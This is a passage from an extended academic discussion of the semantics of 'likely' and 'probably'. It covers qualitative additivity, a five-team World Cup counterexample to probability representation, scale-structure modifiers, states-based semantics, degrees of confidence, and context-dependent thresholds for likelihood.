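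The probabilistic account has difficulties of its own with the stars. If each number has probability zero, then a googol of stars (1 followed by a hundred zeros) is no more likely than a contradiction, which Marushak agrees is absurd. Lassiter avoids zero probabilities for speeds by treating "35 miles per hour" as a small range around 35, but this doesn't help with stars, which come in whole numbers. Marushak instead adds two conditions to the probabilistic clause. For A to be at least as likely as B,

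- the probability of A must be at least that of B,
- A must be possible if B is, and
- A must be certain if B is, where "certain" means true in every live world.

A googol of stars is possible and a contradiction is not, so the googol is now more likely.

This amended account still makes "there are ten billion or a hundred billion stars" exactly as likely as "there are a hundred billion stars", because both have probability zero and both are possible but not certain. It therefore gives up Lassiter's suggested pattern, on which "A or B" is more likely than B whenever "A but not B" has some likelihood. Marushak defends the result by saying that the two propositions are false in the same number of worlds, infinitely many in each case. His defence seems weak, because that way of counting also gives as many even numbers as numbers, and he calls it odd when the pairing rule makes "even" as likely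 as "some number". Still, his amended account keeps the inference about rain and high winds, which the unrestricted pairing rule loses and which is much harder to give up than Lassiter's pattern. The objection succeeds against the pairing rule as it stands, although the probabilistic account loses an inference too.

### Ranking propositions directly

A ranking of propositions does not have to come from a ranking of worlds. Holliday and Icard also consider models that simply contain a likelihood ordering, on which the theorist imposes conditions:

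- Every proposition is at least as likely as a contradiction.
- A contradiction is not at least as likely as something certain.
- If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- Comparing A with B gives the same result after we remove the worlds they share.

Under the last condition, *qualitative additivity*, a possibility included on both sides of a comparison makes no difference to it. Their example is the football World Cup, which only one team can win. "Brazil or Qatar will win" is at least as likely as "the United States or Qatar will win" exactly when "Brazil will win" is at least as likely as "the United States will win".

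This condition explains much of what addition explained before. To compare "A or B" with B, we remove the B-worlds from both sides, which leaves "A but not B" on one side and a contradiction on the other. So "A or B" is more likely than B exactly when "A but not B" is more likely than a contradiction, which is the pattern Lassiter suggested. The condition also avoids the problem with the stars. To compare "even" with "some number", we remove the even numbers from both sides, which leaves a contradiction and "odd". "Even" is therefore less likely than "some number" as long as "odd" is more likely than a contradiction, regardless of the doubling map.

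A ranking needs transitivity as well as qualitative additivity to explain the same inferences. Kratzer's revised rule satisfies additivity because it discards the worlds two propositions share before comparing them, but it is not transitive. For a fair die, it makes "two" at least as likely as "one", and "one" at least as likely as "two or three", but it does not make "two" at least as likely as "two or three".

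Suzuki's *Epistemic Modals, Qualitative Probability, and Nonstandard Probability* develops a ranking of propositions that passes Yalcin's tests with no limit on the number of worlds. The conditions he places on the ranking are stronger than qualitative additivity. They guarantee that some additive measure fits the ranking, if the measure may use *infinitesimals*, numbers above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A particular number of stars could then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. Suzuki treats the ranking as basic and the measure as one way to represent it.

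One might object that writing the conditions directly into the model assumes what needed explaining. Holliday and Icard expect this objection and admit that suitable conditions can produce any logic one likes. Kratzer's theory at least explained where the ranking came from. But a probabilistic semantics also starts by assuming an additive measure, so the objection doesn't obviously favour probability.

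Their remaining option uses numbers, but the numbers need only satisfy qualitative additivity. We can make such a measure by squaring each of Ana's probabilities. Rain goes from 0.30 to 0.09, snow from 0.10 to 0.01, and "rainy or snowy" from 0.40 to 0.16. Squaring doesn't change the order of the propositions, so qualitative additivity still holds. Finite additivity fails, because 0.09 + 0.01 is 0.10, not 0.16. Holliday and Icard show that all measures of this kind validate the thirteen good patterns and none of the three bad ones.

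People seem to find qualitative additivity natural. In a preliminary online study that Holliday and Icard mention, every participant accepted the equivalence in sentences like those about Brazil and Qatar. But *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which people tend to prefer a bet on A to the same bet on B, but prefer a bet on "B or C" to one on "A or C", although C excludes both A and B. If people bet on whatever they find more likely, these choices violate qualitative additivity. The two findings are compatible if the choices reflect something besides likelihood, such as a dislike of unknown odds.

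### Five teams and no probabilities

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that the conditions on a likelihood ordering would always guarantee a matching probability measure, at least when any two propositions are comparable. If he had been right, direct rankings and probability measures would have had the same logic, and the dispute would have mattered much less. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an example that has only five possible outcomes. Holliday and Icard turn it into claims about a World Cup that Argentina, Brazil, China, Denmark or England will win:

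| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| Argentina or England {a,e} | China or Denmark {c,d} |
| Brazil or China {b,c} | Argentina or Denmark {a,d} |
| Denmark {d} | Argentina or China {a,c} |
| Argentina, China or Denmark {a,c,d} | Brazil or England {b,e} |

Suppose that some probability measure fits all four claims, and let each letter stand for the probability that the team wins. In each row the sum on the left is greater than the sum on the right. Adding up the rows, the total on the left must then be greater than the total on the right. But the left column adds up to

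(a + e) + (b + c) + d + (a + c + d) = 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e,

and the right column adds up to

(c + d) + (a + d) + (a + c) + (b + e) = 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e.

The totals are the same, so no probability measure fits all four claims. Any three of them can be true together. For example, if Argentina and China each have probability 1/13, Denmark has 3/13, and Brazil and England each have 4/13, then the first three claims are true. The fourth is false, because the side it ranks as more likely has probability 5/13 and the other side has 8/13.

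All four claims are still compatible with qualitative additivity, and one can extend them to a complete ranking of every proposition about the five teams. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that with four outcomes or fewer, every complete ranking that meets the conditions matches some probability measure, so examples with coins or three kinds of weather could not have revealed the difference.

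To rule out the combination, we need a principle that logicians call *finite cancellation*. It applies to two equally long lists of propositions when every world belongs to as many propositions in the first list as in the second. The two columns of the table are such lists, since Argentina occurs twice in each, Brazil once in each, and so on. If every proposition in the first list except the last is at least as likely as its counterpart in the second, then the last proposition in the second list must be at least as likely as its counterpart in the first. For lists of three, the principle adds nothing to qualitative additivity, but for lists of four it excludes the World Cup claims. Longer lists give an endless series of stronger principles, and the logic of a probability measure contains all of them.

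The pairing rule excludes the four claims too, because it has the same logic as sets of probability measures. So although it uses no numbers, it commits speakers to much more than qualitative additivity does.

### How far do speakers' judgements reach?

Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers have any clear intuition that the four World Cup claims are inconsistent. If speakers have no such intuition, the entailment data give no reason to go beyond qualitative additivity, because this is the simplest example that could provide such a reason, and the examples needed for longer lists are even more complicated.

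One could reply that semantics always idealises. People also fail to recognise long tautologies of ordinary logic, and nobody concludes that "and" and "not" have a weaker logic than the textbook one. Holliday and Icard answer that a long tautology follows by small steps from principles that speakers do find obvious. The cancellation principles for longer lists don't seem to follow from anything simpler.

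Holliday and Icard accept that theorists have to explain away the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more likely than A. But if theorists treat speakers as mistaken about Linda the bank teller, they need a reason not to treat them as mistaken about the World Cup. One possible reason is that the mistake about Linda is easy to point out, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If someone asserts all four claims about the World Cup, it is less clear what they have overlooked.

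Ibeling and colleagues explain that qualitative additivity works like ordinary addition when the propositions exclude one another. It fails in the World Cup example because the same teams appear in several claims, and joining "Argentina wins" to itself with "or" doesn't produce anything twice as likely. *Polarisation*, a rule that goes back to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, solves this problem by using a new proposition to split an existing one into two equally likely halves. Ibeling and colleagues prove that qualitative additivity and polarisation, together with a few basic principles, yield the whole logic of a single probability measure.

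A fair coin that has nothing to do with football can do the splitting. Each team is as likely to win with the coin landing heads as with it landing tails. Suppose the first three World Cup claims are true. We can then reason as follows:

1. By the first claim, "Argentina or England wins, and heads" is more likely than "China or Denmark wins, and heads".
2. By the second claim, "Brazil or China wins, and tails" is more likely than "Argentina or Denmark wins, and tails".
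3. These propositions don't overlap, so we can join the two more likely ones and the two less likely ones. Argentina and China now each appear once on both sides, with equally likely halves, and we can remove them. What remains is that "England wins with heads, or Brazil wins with tails" is more likely than "Denmark wins".
4. The coin is fair, so "England wins with tails, or Brazil wins with heads" is also more likely than "Denmark wins". By the third claim, it is therefore more likely than "Argentina or China wins".
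5. Joining the results of steps 3 and 4, "Brazil or England wins" is more likely than "Argentina, China or Denmark wins". This contradicts the fourth claim.

Each step is fairly intuitive and involves no numbers. The argument weakens the claim that the longer cancellation principles have no simpler basis. Someone who asserts all four claims and agrees that an unrelated fair coin could be tossed has overlooked something that could be explained to them.

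It doesn't quite refute Holliday and Icard. The rule assumes that we can always add such a coin and keep all the old comparisons, and a speaker who ranks the teams in the forbidden way could deny that the coin always divides an outcome into two equally likely halves. Holliday and Icard had already doubted that further conditions of this general kind, which guarantee a matching measure, would be easier to justify from the meaning of "at least as likely as". The existence of fair coins does look more like a fact about the world than a fact about English. But the speaker in this example would have to say that Argentina's winning with heads and its winning with tails differ in likelihood, or something similar about another team, and it is hard to imagine anyone saying that.

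Another reply is that the four claims are inconsistent because a rational person would not hold all of them at once, whatever people's untutored reactions. Holliday and Icard respond that linguists normally rely on speakers' judgments about what follows from what, not on how people ought to reason. They add that experts disagree about the norm itself. The logician Haim Gaifman counted qualitative additivity, but nothing stronger, as part of the "hard core" of reasoning under uncertainty, and the probability theorist Terrence Fine argued in 1973 that comparisons need not all fit an additive measure. Someone convinced that additive probability is the best theory of uncertainty can still adopt it to tidy up ordinary talk. Holliday and Icard consider that position coherent but point out that it is no longer an empirical claim about what speakers mean.

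Their caution could also rule out principles they accept. Cresswell, who built degrees of height out of comparisons, was willing to leave even transitivity out of the meaning of "taller than". If semantics should assume as little as possible, it may have to drop qualitative additivity as well. It seems reasonable to require that a principle either strike speakers as correct or follow from principles that do. Qualitative additivity meets this standard, and full additivity comes closer to meeting it than the World Cup example first suggests.

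### What separates qualitative from quantitative reasoning?

So far "qualitative" has meant roughly "without numbers". Ibeling and colleagues examine several ways to define the term precisely and find that the usual definitions don't mark an important boundary.

Leaving sums of probabilities out of a logic, and keeping only comparisons such as "more likely than", makes the logic harder to state without making it any easier to use. When the language can express sums, a short finite list of axioms is enough. When it has only comparisons, no finite list is enough unless it includes a powerful extra rule such as polarisation. Checking whether a set of claims is consistent belongs to the same class of computational difficulty in both cases. One suggestion, nonetheless, is that reasoning is qualitative if its language contains no numbers or arithmetic, which would make comparisons qualitative but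 not sums.

Another suggestion is that reasoning is qualitative if we can interpret it without numbers. Ibeling and colleagues show that we can replace the probability of a proposition with a row of identical letters. Longer rows represent more likely propositions, and joining two rows end to end replaces addition. All the principles for comparing sums of probabilities still hold. A theory of "likely" can therefore be fully additive without using numbers, and this definition would count it as qualitative.

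They find a firmer boundary between reasoning that only adds probabilities and reasoning that also multiplies them. Sentences with no arithmetic in them can still require multiplication. Suppose someone says that "A and B" is as likely as not, and that A is as likely given B as B is by itself. The first claim means that P(A and B) = ½. The second means that P(A and B) / P(B) = P(B). Together they give P(B) × P(B) = ½, so P(B) is 1/√2 (about 0.71), which no fraction of whole numbers equals exactly. Any consistent set of claims that makes only unconditional comparisons can be satisfied by probabilities that are all fractions of whole numbers.

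Checking whether a set of statements is consistent probably also becomes harder at the same boundary. For statements that only compare or add likelihoods, it is about as hard as checking consistency in ordinary propositional logic. Once the language can say that two events are independent, or compare likelihoods given different conditions, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

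Ibeling and colleagues also doubt that comparisons have a special psychological status. People's comparisons break the basic axioms too, as the conjunction fallacy shows, even if people seem able to judge which of two events is more likely when they cannot put a number on either. A judgement that two events are equally likely may also be less stable than a judgement that one is more than twice as likely as the other, because a small change of mind can overturn the first without affecting the second.

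## Do phrases such as "70 percent likely" and "twice as likely" settle the matter?

Nearly all the evidence so far has come from sentences without numbers, but English speakers also say that rain is "70 percent likely" or "three times as likely as snow". These phrases suggest a much shorter argument for the numerical view. If "likely" only ranks rain above snow, there is no quantity for "three times" to multiply. Lassiter has criticised ranking theories on these grounds, as Cariani and colleagues note in a draft of their paper. Defenders of rankings doubt that we need the mathematics of probability to explain more than a few specialised ways of talking.

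### How "likely" combines with other words

On the standard degree account, "likely" stands for a function L that takes a proposition A and returns its degree of likelihood, L(A). L(rain) is a degree, like a height of 178 centimetres, so it is neither true nor false. Another expression has to turn it into a claim. In Ana's forecast, dry weather has probability 0.60, rain 0.30 and snow 0.10, and the numerical view identifies L with these probabilities.

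- "More" takes a degree and requires L to exceed it. In "Rain is more likely than snow", the words "than snow" supply L(snow), so the sentence is true if L(rain) > L(snow). For Ana, 0.30 > 0.10.
- The silent "pos" requires L to reach a threshold *t* from the context. "Dry weather is likely" is true if L(dry) ≥ *t*. If *t* is 0.5, Ana's 0.60 is enough.
- A percentage names a degree. "Rain is 30 percent likely" is true if L(rain) = 0.30.
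- "Three times as" multiplies a degree. "Rain is three times as likely as snow" is true if L(rain) = 3 × L(snow), and 0.30 is three times 0.10.

The clauses for "more" and "pos" only require propositions to be ordered by likelihood. Following Cresswell, we could replace L(rain) with the group of all propositions exactly as likely as rain, and both clauses would still work. The clauses for "30 percent" and "three times as" would fail, because there is no such thing as three times a group of propositions. The argument for numbers then adds that "likely" is the same word in all four sentences, so if it contributes a number in two of them, it also does so in the other two.

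The phrase "twice as likely" may not show that "likely" assigns numbers, since people also say "twice as happy" and "twice as beautiful", and few linguists would conclude that "beautiful" assigns numbers to faces. But ratios of likelihood can be right or wrong in a way that ratios of beauty can't. If a bag holds three red marbles and one blue one, drawing a red marble is three times as likely as drawing a blue one, and someone who says "five times" has made a mistake. "Almost certain" is weaker evidence for numbers, because "almost" also goes with "dead" and "asleep". At most it suggests that likelihood has a maximum that things can approach.

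### Do "possible", "likely" and "certain" share a scale?

Lassiter's *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* proposes a single scale, closed at both ends, on which a proposition is possible if its probability is above 0, likely if its probability reaches a threshold that depends on context, and certain if its probability is 1. This explains why whatever is certain is also likely, and whatever is likely is also possible.

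Modifiers can test whether a scale has these ends. "Completely", as in "completely flat", needs a top. "Slightly" goes with scales that have a bottom but no top, such as the scale of dirtiness. "Half" needs both ends, because it picks out the point midway between them. Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, reports roughly these judgements:

| Modifier | full | dirty | big | certain | likely |
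|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| completely | good | bad | bad | good | bad |
| slightly | bad | good | bad | bad | bad |
| half | good | bad | bad | doubtful | bad |
| a percentage | good | bad | bad | good only when high | doubtful, but people say it |

"Likely" behaves like "big", except that it sometimes accepts a percentage. On a scale closed at both ends, it should have behaved like "full".

Klecha's main objection starts from the linguist Christopher Kennedy's principle about the positive form of an adjective ("tall" rather than "taller"). If the adjective's scale has an end that can serve as the threshold, the positive form must use it, and context sets the threshold only when there is no such end. "Full" applies only at the top of its scale, "bent" applies anywhere above the bottom, and "tall" has to rely on context. By this principle, the positive forms of two adjectives on the same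 scale can't have different thresholds. If "possible", "likely" and "certain" shared a closed scale, all three should require its maximum.

Klecha therefore separates "likely" from "possible", which he argues is not gradable at all. In the spoken part of a large corpus of American English, about 18 percent of the uses of "likely" were comparative, but only 0.18 percent of the uses of "possible" were. The averages were 9 percent for the other gradable adjectives he checked and 0.15 percent for non-gradable ones such as "dead". "Quite possible" is common, but he treats it as an idiom because almost no other degree word can modify "possible".

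"Certain" is gradable, but Klecha gives it a scale of confidence rather than probability. If a candidate's victory couldn't be less likely, her defeat couldn't be more likely. But if her victory couldn't be less certain, her defeat couldn't be less certain either. When nobody knows who will win, victory and defeat are both very uncertain, but they can't both be very improbable.

He proposes a scale for "likely" that runs between 0 and 1 but includes neither. Percentages still fit this scale because he treats "70 percent" as a measure phrase like "two metres". Rain can be 50 percent likely but not "half likely", just as a person can be two metres tall but not "half tall".

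Lassiter explains the failed tests differently. He thinks "completely" and "half" need both a scale with a top and an adjective whose positive form means reaching that top. In his view, "likely" meets only the first condition, so percentages are the one reliable test for its scale. Klecha finds this unmotivated, since no other modifier works like percentages and no other adjective seems to combine a closed scale with a threshold that depends on context.

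"Confident" looks like an adjective of the kind that Klecha could not find. In the published version of their paper, Cariani and colleagues put "confident" and "certain" on one ordering with a top, and being confident does not require reaching it. If they are right, Kennedy's principle is too strict, and Klecha's main objection to a shared scale is much weaker. But "confident" is also a problem for Lassiter. "Completely confident" is good English even though one can be confident without being certain, so "completely" can modify an adjective whose positive form doesn't require reaching the top. Lassiter would then need another explanation of why "completely likely" is bad, and Klecha's open scale provides one.

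The open scale also has a drawback, because it gives no degree of likelihood to contradictions or to anything true in every live world. As a result, some of the obvious patterns on Yalcin's list, such as that rain is at least as likely as a contradiction, lack a truth value. Klecha can reply that hardly anyone says such things, and that it sounds odd to call a candidate's re-election more likely than that two and two make five.

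Whoever is right, the ends of the scale don't settle whether "likely" is numerical, because a likelihood ordering without numbers can also have a top and a bottom, and a theorist can exclude them just as Klecha excludes 0 and 1. Holliday and Icard asked whether a grammatical test could reveal finite additivity, and the modifiers "completely" and "slightly" can't reveal it. "Half" would have been better evidence, because a midpoint requires distances, but it can't modify "likely". Klecha does assume an additive function for "likely", but he bases this on Yalcin's and Lassiter's arguments about "or", not on any modifier.

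### "Probably" and "likely"

Hamblin's original question was about "probably", and the argument from modifiers barely applies to that word. "Very probably" and "most probably" are fine, but nobody says "It will 70 percent probably rain" or "It will three times as probably rain as snow". "70 percent" and "three times as" work about as well with the adjective "probable" as they do with "likely". Cariani and colleagues assume in their draft that "likely" and "probable" are perfect synonyms, and give no separate entry for the adverb.

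Grammar is a better explanation than the lack of a scale for why "probably" can't take a percentage. In American English "likely" can also be an adverb, as in "It will likely rain", and then it can't take a percentage either. "It will 70 percent likely rain" is as bad as "It will 70 percent probably rain". Yet the adverb "likely" presumably means much the same as the adjective. Other adverbs that comment on a whole sentence are similar. We can say it is twice as fortunate that one person survived as that another did, but not that one person "twice as fortunately" survived.

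Lassiter gives the same kind of explanation for "might" and "must". He thinks their meanings involve degrees but that syntax prevents them from combining with degree words. Klecha objects that "possible" also resists degree words, even though it is an adjective and the syntax should allow them. This objection doesn't apply to "probably", because the adjective "probable" does accept degree words.

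Yalcin's test with "suppose" gives some evidence that "probably" and "likely" belong in the same category. Cariani and colleagues observe that "Suppose it's raining but it is probably not raining" sounds wrong, and so does a version with "more likely". The sentence sounds fine if its second half is "I am confident it is not raining", because people can suppose that they are confident but mistaken.

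It is therefore reasonable to treat "It will probably rain" and "It is likely to rain" as near-synonyms without treating the two words as interchangeable. The simplest way to do this is to build the threshold into the adverb. "Probably" would then mean what "likely" and the silent "pos" mean together, with no place for a percentage. An argument that starts from "70 percent likely" would apply to "probably" only if we assumed this connection. Hamblin could accept that "70 percent" is a numerical expression and still deny that someone who says "It's probably going to rain" is using one.

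### Likelihood as a state

Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood reject the premise that if "likely" contributes a number in some phrases, it must do so in all of them. In their view, it never contributes one. In the 2024 version of their paper, they work this out in detail for "confident" and "confidence", and say only that the account can in principle extend to "likely". Their full account of "likely" is in an earlier draft.

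"More" goes with adjectives and nouns, as in "more likely" and "more likelihood", and the two comparatives seem to mean the same. The standard degree account builds a measure into the adjective's meaning, but linguists usually suppose that with a noun like "coffee" the measure comes from "more" or a silent word beside it. "More" then needs two meanings. Cariani and colleagues give it one meaning by treating adjectives like nouns, with no measure built in.

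They say that both kinds of word describe *states* rather than a measure. "Mary is tall" means that Mary is in a certain kind of state of height, and all states of height are ordered. The shortest person in the world is also in a state of height, but one too low in the order to count as tallness. Part of the evidence that "likely" describes states is causal. Warm air can lower the probability of snow, and the likelihood of snow can lead someone to wear boots, which suggests that these words refer to something that can have causes and effects.

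In the draft, the order for "likely" is a ranking of propositions that obeys qualitative additivity. "It is likely to snow" then works as follows:

1. There is a state of likelihood that concerns the proposition that it will snow.
2. The ranking gives this proposition a place among the others.
3. The sentence is true if that place is high enough, which in the simplest case means that snow ranks above no snow.

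This theory uses neither numbers nor degrees. In the published version, the cut-off is part of the adjective's meaning, so the theory also doesn't need the silent "pos", for which there is little independent evidence. The versions define the cut-off slightly differently. The draft compares the proposition with a contrasting one, usually its negation, while the published account of "confident" compares a state with a threshold state.

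The word "more" uses the whole order instead of the cut-off. It also introduces a function μ from states to degrees, which must give higher-ranked states higher degrees. "It is more likely to snow than to rain" is true if μ gives the snow state a higher degree than the rain state. Since the cut-off no longer applies, snow can be more likely than rain without being likely.

"It is 35 percent likely to snow" also needs a measure. Cariani and colleagues say in the draft that its truth conditions "may well involve a measure function". If the analysis follows the one for "more", the sentence would be true if there is a state of likelihood that concerns snow and μ assigns it the value 0.35. "Likely" contributes the same state and ranking as before, and "35 percent" adds the number.

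This division of labour fits a 1940 remark by the probability theorist Bernard Koopman, whom Holliday and Icard (2013) quote, that a numerical probability is a mathematical construct people derive from a more basic intuition under very special conditions. The draft makes a similar claim about grammar.

### What must "percent" measure?

Sometimes only one additive measure μ fits a ranking. Suppose the four outcomes in one of the draft's examples are rain with wind, rain alone, wind alone, and neither. Rain with wind is as likely as not, and the other three are equally likely. The only measure that fits gives ½ to rain with wind and 1/6 to each of the others, so rain is two-thirds likely. But Ana and Boris share a ranking even though Ana gives snow 10 percent and Boris gives it 20 percent. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether "It is 20 percent likely to snow" is true, and the context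 has to supply more information.

No additive measure fits the ranking of the five football teams from the World Cup example. In the draft, μ is then a function that follows the ranking but obeys only qualitative additivity. Cariani and colleagues think such rankings hardly ever come up in ordinary talk. They conclude that we can safely generalise that speakers use probability measures in virtually all such talk, but that the meaning of "likely" doesn't guarantee it.

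That answer is odd for percentages. If μ is not additive, there must be two incompatible propositions whose percentages don't add up to the percentage for "one or the other". For example, a win for China might be 10 percent likely, a win for Denmark 20 percent, and a win for one or the other 40 percent. Most people would think that someone who said this had misunderstood percentages. It seems better to say that "percent" requires an additive measure, and that a sentence with a percentage is neither true nor false relative to a ranking without one. The draft's account could accept this change and keep everything it says about "likely to snow".

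Ratios are harder for the account to explain. Suppose the train has a 0.8 probability of being late and the bus 0.4. English speakers would call a late train twice as likely as a late bus. If we square the probabilities, we get 0.64 and 0.16, and the late train would be four times as likely. If we use odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, we get 4 and 2/3, and it would be six times as likely. All three methods rank every pair of events the same way, so requiring μ to respect the ranking doesn't determine which method to use. But "twice" is correct, and statisticians warn against errors like "six times".

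On the numerical view, the word "likely" itself determines the measure, whereas on the states-based view something else has to, so one would expect the measure to vary. It does vary with some nouns. For example, there can be more water than sand by volume and more sand than water by weight. Cariani and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found a case in which "likely" or "confident" allows two measures. This favours the numerical view only modestly, because they were looking for comparisons with "more" that are true on one measure and false on another, and there would be few of those if every measure must respect a fixed ranking.

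A defender could answer that "twice as tall" never means having twice the squared height either, and nobody thinks this is peculiar to "tall". Perhaps ratios and percentages always call for an additive measure when one is available. A tank that is 30 percent full of oil and 10 percent full of water is 40 percent full. For "likely", this rule would select probability, which is additive. The rule would be part of the meaning of "percent" and "twice", so "likely" would need only a ranking of propositions and a way to join them with "or".

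The states-based account removes the dispute over "likely" and "more likely", where nothing in the sentence calls for particular numbers. For "70 percent likely" and "twice as likely", the dispute becomes one about what "percent" and "twice" mean. This is some progress, because everyone accepts that "percent" is a numerical word. But the numerical view is still arguably simpler, since it uses one function in all four kinds of sentence and needs no extra rule to choose the measure. The modifiers show that likelihood *can* have an additive measure, and both sides can explain that.

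### Percentages of confidence

If "percent" always implied an additive measure, it should do so with other adjectives that accept it, including "confident". Jeremy Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* (2024) that, in ordinary English, being 70 percent confident of rain is not the same as thinking that rain is 70 percent likely. Philosophers often treat the two as the same, because they define a person's *subjective probabilities* as that person's degrees of confidence. Goodman accepts that "how likely she thinks it is" refers to a subjective probability, but denies that "how confident she is" does.

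In one of Goodman's examples, Carl, a track coach, thinks that Petra will win a race against Quinn and Rita. We can ask how likely Carl thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it is strange to ask how confident he is that she will, since he thinks she won't. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only in what they think is true. He uses "think" in a weak sense. Someone who gives a tennis player a 25 percent chance of winning a tournament can think that the player will win, as long as nobody else has a better chance.

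In another example, Juan thinks it 90 percent likely that he weighs at least 75 kilograms and 90 percent likely that he weighs at most 77. The probability that both are true could be as low as 80 percent. If being confident meant having a subjective probability of at least 85 percent, Juan could be confident of each without being confident that he weighs between 75 and 77 kilograms. But describing him that way sounds contradictory. By contrast, several things can each be likely without being likely together. A fair die is likely not to show one, likely not to show two, and so on for each face, but it must show one of the six.

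Goodman's own theory uses probabilities to calculate a person's degree of confidence, which is a different quantity. It ranks the possible answers to a question by probability, then forms groups from the top down, starting with the most probable answer, then the top two, and so on (tied answers go in together). A person's degree of confidence in a claim A is the total probability of the largest group in which every answer makes A true.

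Suppose Ann will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is how many flips this will take. The answer "one" has probability 1/2, "two" has 1/4, "three" has 1/8, and so on. Her subjective probability that it won't take exactly two flips is 0.75. But her degree of confidence is only 0.5, because the only group of top answers that leaves out "two" contains just "one". For "at most five flips", her subjective probability and her degree of confidence are both 31/32, because the proposition covers exactly the top five answers. Goodman thinks that the answers people offer to a question are nearly always of this second kind, which would explain why the difference is so hard to notice.

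The theory has trouble with some ordinary sentences. "Carl is more confident that Petra will win than that Quinn will" sounds fine, but Carl can't think that both will win, so on Goodman's account he has no degree of confidence about Quinn to compare. Cariani and colleagues also readily describe a weatherman as 20 percent confident that it will rain, though he presumably thinks it won't. Goodman allows that many academics use "confident" as a synonym for their technical term, and that this use has become second nature for some people. He leaves open how common it is among other speakers. The example of Juan's weight is harder to explain away than the race, because it involves only propositions that Juan thinks are true.

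If Goodman is right even about some uses, a percentage doesn't always measure a probability. Ann would be 50 percent confident that the coin will take one flip and also 50 percent confident that it won't take two, although the second also allows for three or more flips. But the coin is 50 percent likely to take one flip and 75 percent likely not to take two. Since both cases use the same word "percent", the additive measure behind "75 percent likely" must come at least partly from "likely".

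## How probable must an event be before it counts as likely?

A plain sentence such as "Rain is likely" needs only a cut-off, while percentages and ratios need a measure of likelihood. The simplest proposal is that an event is likely if it is more likely than not, or, in numerical terms, if its probability is above ½. Both sides of the dispute about numbers can adopt this proposal.

### What the one-half rule explains

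Under this rule, as on Yalcin's account of "probable", an event and its negation can't both be likely. Similarly, if only one candidate can win an election, at most one is likely to win.

It also follows that any two likely events can happen together. If rain has a probability of 0.6 and high winds have a probability of 0.7, the sum is 1.3, so the probability of both is at least 0.3. A cut-off of 0.4 would not guarantee any of these results.

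A cut-off of 0.7 would also guarantee all of them, so they don't establish one half as the cut-off. The one-half rule also implies that anything more likely than not is likely, which is less obvious. Many people would hesitate to say that a coin with a 51 percent chance of landing heads is likely to land heads. But events with a probability below ½ have caused the most trouble for the rule.

### Favourites with less than half the probability

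Cariani and colleagues imagine a basketball fan, Clara, who gives the Warriors a 49 percent chance of winning the NBA title and every other team at most 3 percent. In a discussion of which teams have the best chance, it seems true both that Clara is confident the Warriors will win and that they are likely to win. Yet Clara thinks it slightly more probable that they won't win.

*Talking about probability*, a short paper on the meaning of "probable", reports an experiment in which 425 participants were told about a game show. The host puts 100 balls in an urn, each with a candidate's name on it, and draws one to decide the winner. There were two to five candidates, and candidate A's rivals always had equal or almost equal numbers of balls. Participants judged whether the sentence "The winner is probably candidate A" was true. When A had 40 balls, and so a 40 percent chance of winning, they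 accepted the sentence more often the more rivals A had.

Suppose there are four candidates. Dora has 40 balls, and Emil, Farah and Gus have 20 each. There are three ways to explain why someone might say that Dora is likely to win:

- *Context sets the threshold.* "Likely" requires a certain probability, but in this context 40 percent is enough.
- *"Likely" compares Dora with her rivals.* An outcome is likely if it is more likely than each of the alternatives in its *contrast set*. Dora's 40 percent beats 20 percent three times.
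- *The speaker has made a mistake.* "Likely" means "more likely than not", and Dora's lead over each rival makes her chances seem better than they are.

Now suppose the only question is whether Dora will win. The outcomes are then "Dora" at 40 percent and "someone else" at 60 percent, though nothing in the urn has changed.

| Explanation | Is Dora likely to win against Emil, Farah and Gus (40, 20, 20, 20)? | Is Dora likely to win against "someone else" (40, 60)? |
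|---|---|---|
| Context sets the threshold | Yes, if the threshold is 40 percent or lower | No, if the threshold rises above 40 percent |
| "Likely" compares outcomes | Yes | No |
| The speaker has made a mistake | No, but it is easy to think so | No |

In both cases, the contrast set determines whether the event counts as likely. The threshold account can determine this only if it also includes a reason why the threshold changes when the outcomes are grouped differently.

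### Why would the threshold move?

*Talking about probability* proposes such an explanation, based on what makes "probable" useful. A speaker who has some degree of belief in an outcome can either call it probable or keep quiet. The speaker wants the hearer's degree of belief to be at least as high as their own, and the cost of falling short is the square of the gap. If there are *n* possible outcomes and the speaker keeps quiet, the hearer gives the outcome a probability of 1/*n*. If the speaker calls it probable and the threshold is θ, the hearer's expectation rises to

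θ + (1 − θ)/*n*.

A low threshold means that "probable" tells the hearer little, while a high one leaves the speaker with nothing to say about outcomes that fall just short of it. The best threshold balances these drawbacks, averaged over all the degrees of belief speakers might have. It is about 0.63 when there are two possible outcomes and 0.37 when there are four. Dora's 0.40 is therefore high enough to count as probable when her three rivals are named separately, but not when they are grouped as "someone else".

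The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the answers in the game-show experiment when the model allowed for some random variation in people's thresholds, compared with 0.88 for a simpler rule with a threshold of 1/*n*. This is a good result for such an abstract model, although the simpler rule was deliberately naive. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of their strength, because adding candidates made each rival weaker.

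The problem with a threshold below one half is that an event and its negation can both count as likely. If the threshold is 0.37, it is likely that Dora will win, with probability 0.40, and also likely that she won't, with probability 0.60. It is also likely that Emil or Farah will win, because together they have 40 balls.

An experiment by Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, casts doubt on that last prediction. They told some participants that an exam question would come from a bank of 100 questions about eight countries. The United Kingdom had 25 questions, more than any other country, while Canada, France, Germany and Italy had 25 in total. A question about the United Kingdom was likely according to 89 percent of participants, but only about 40 percent said the same of a question about one of the other four countries. The two outcomes had the same probability,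 so a single threshold would make both likely or neither. A defender could say that grouping the four countries changes the context and raises the threshold, but the threshold would then depend on which outcomes people compare, as it does on the contrast-set account.

### The order of "possible", "likely" and "certain"

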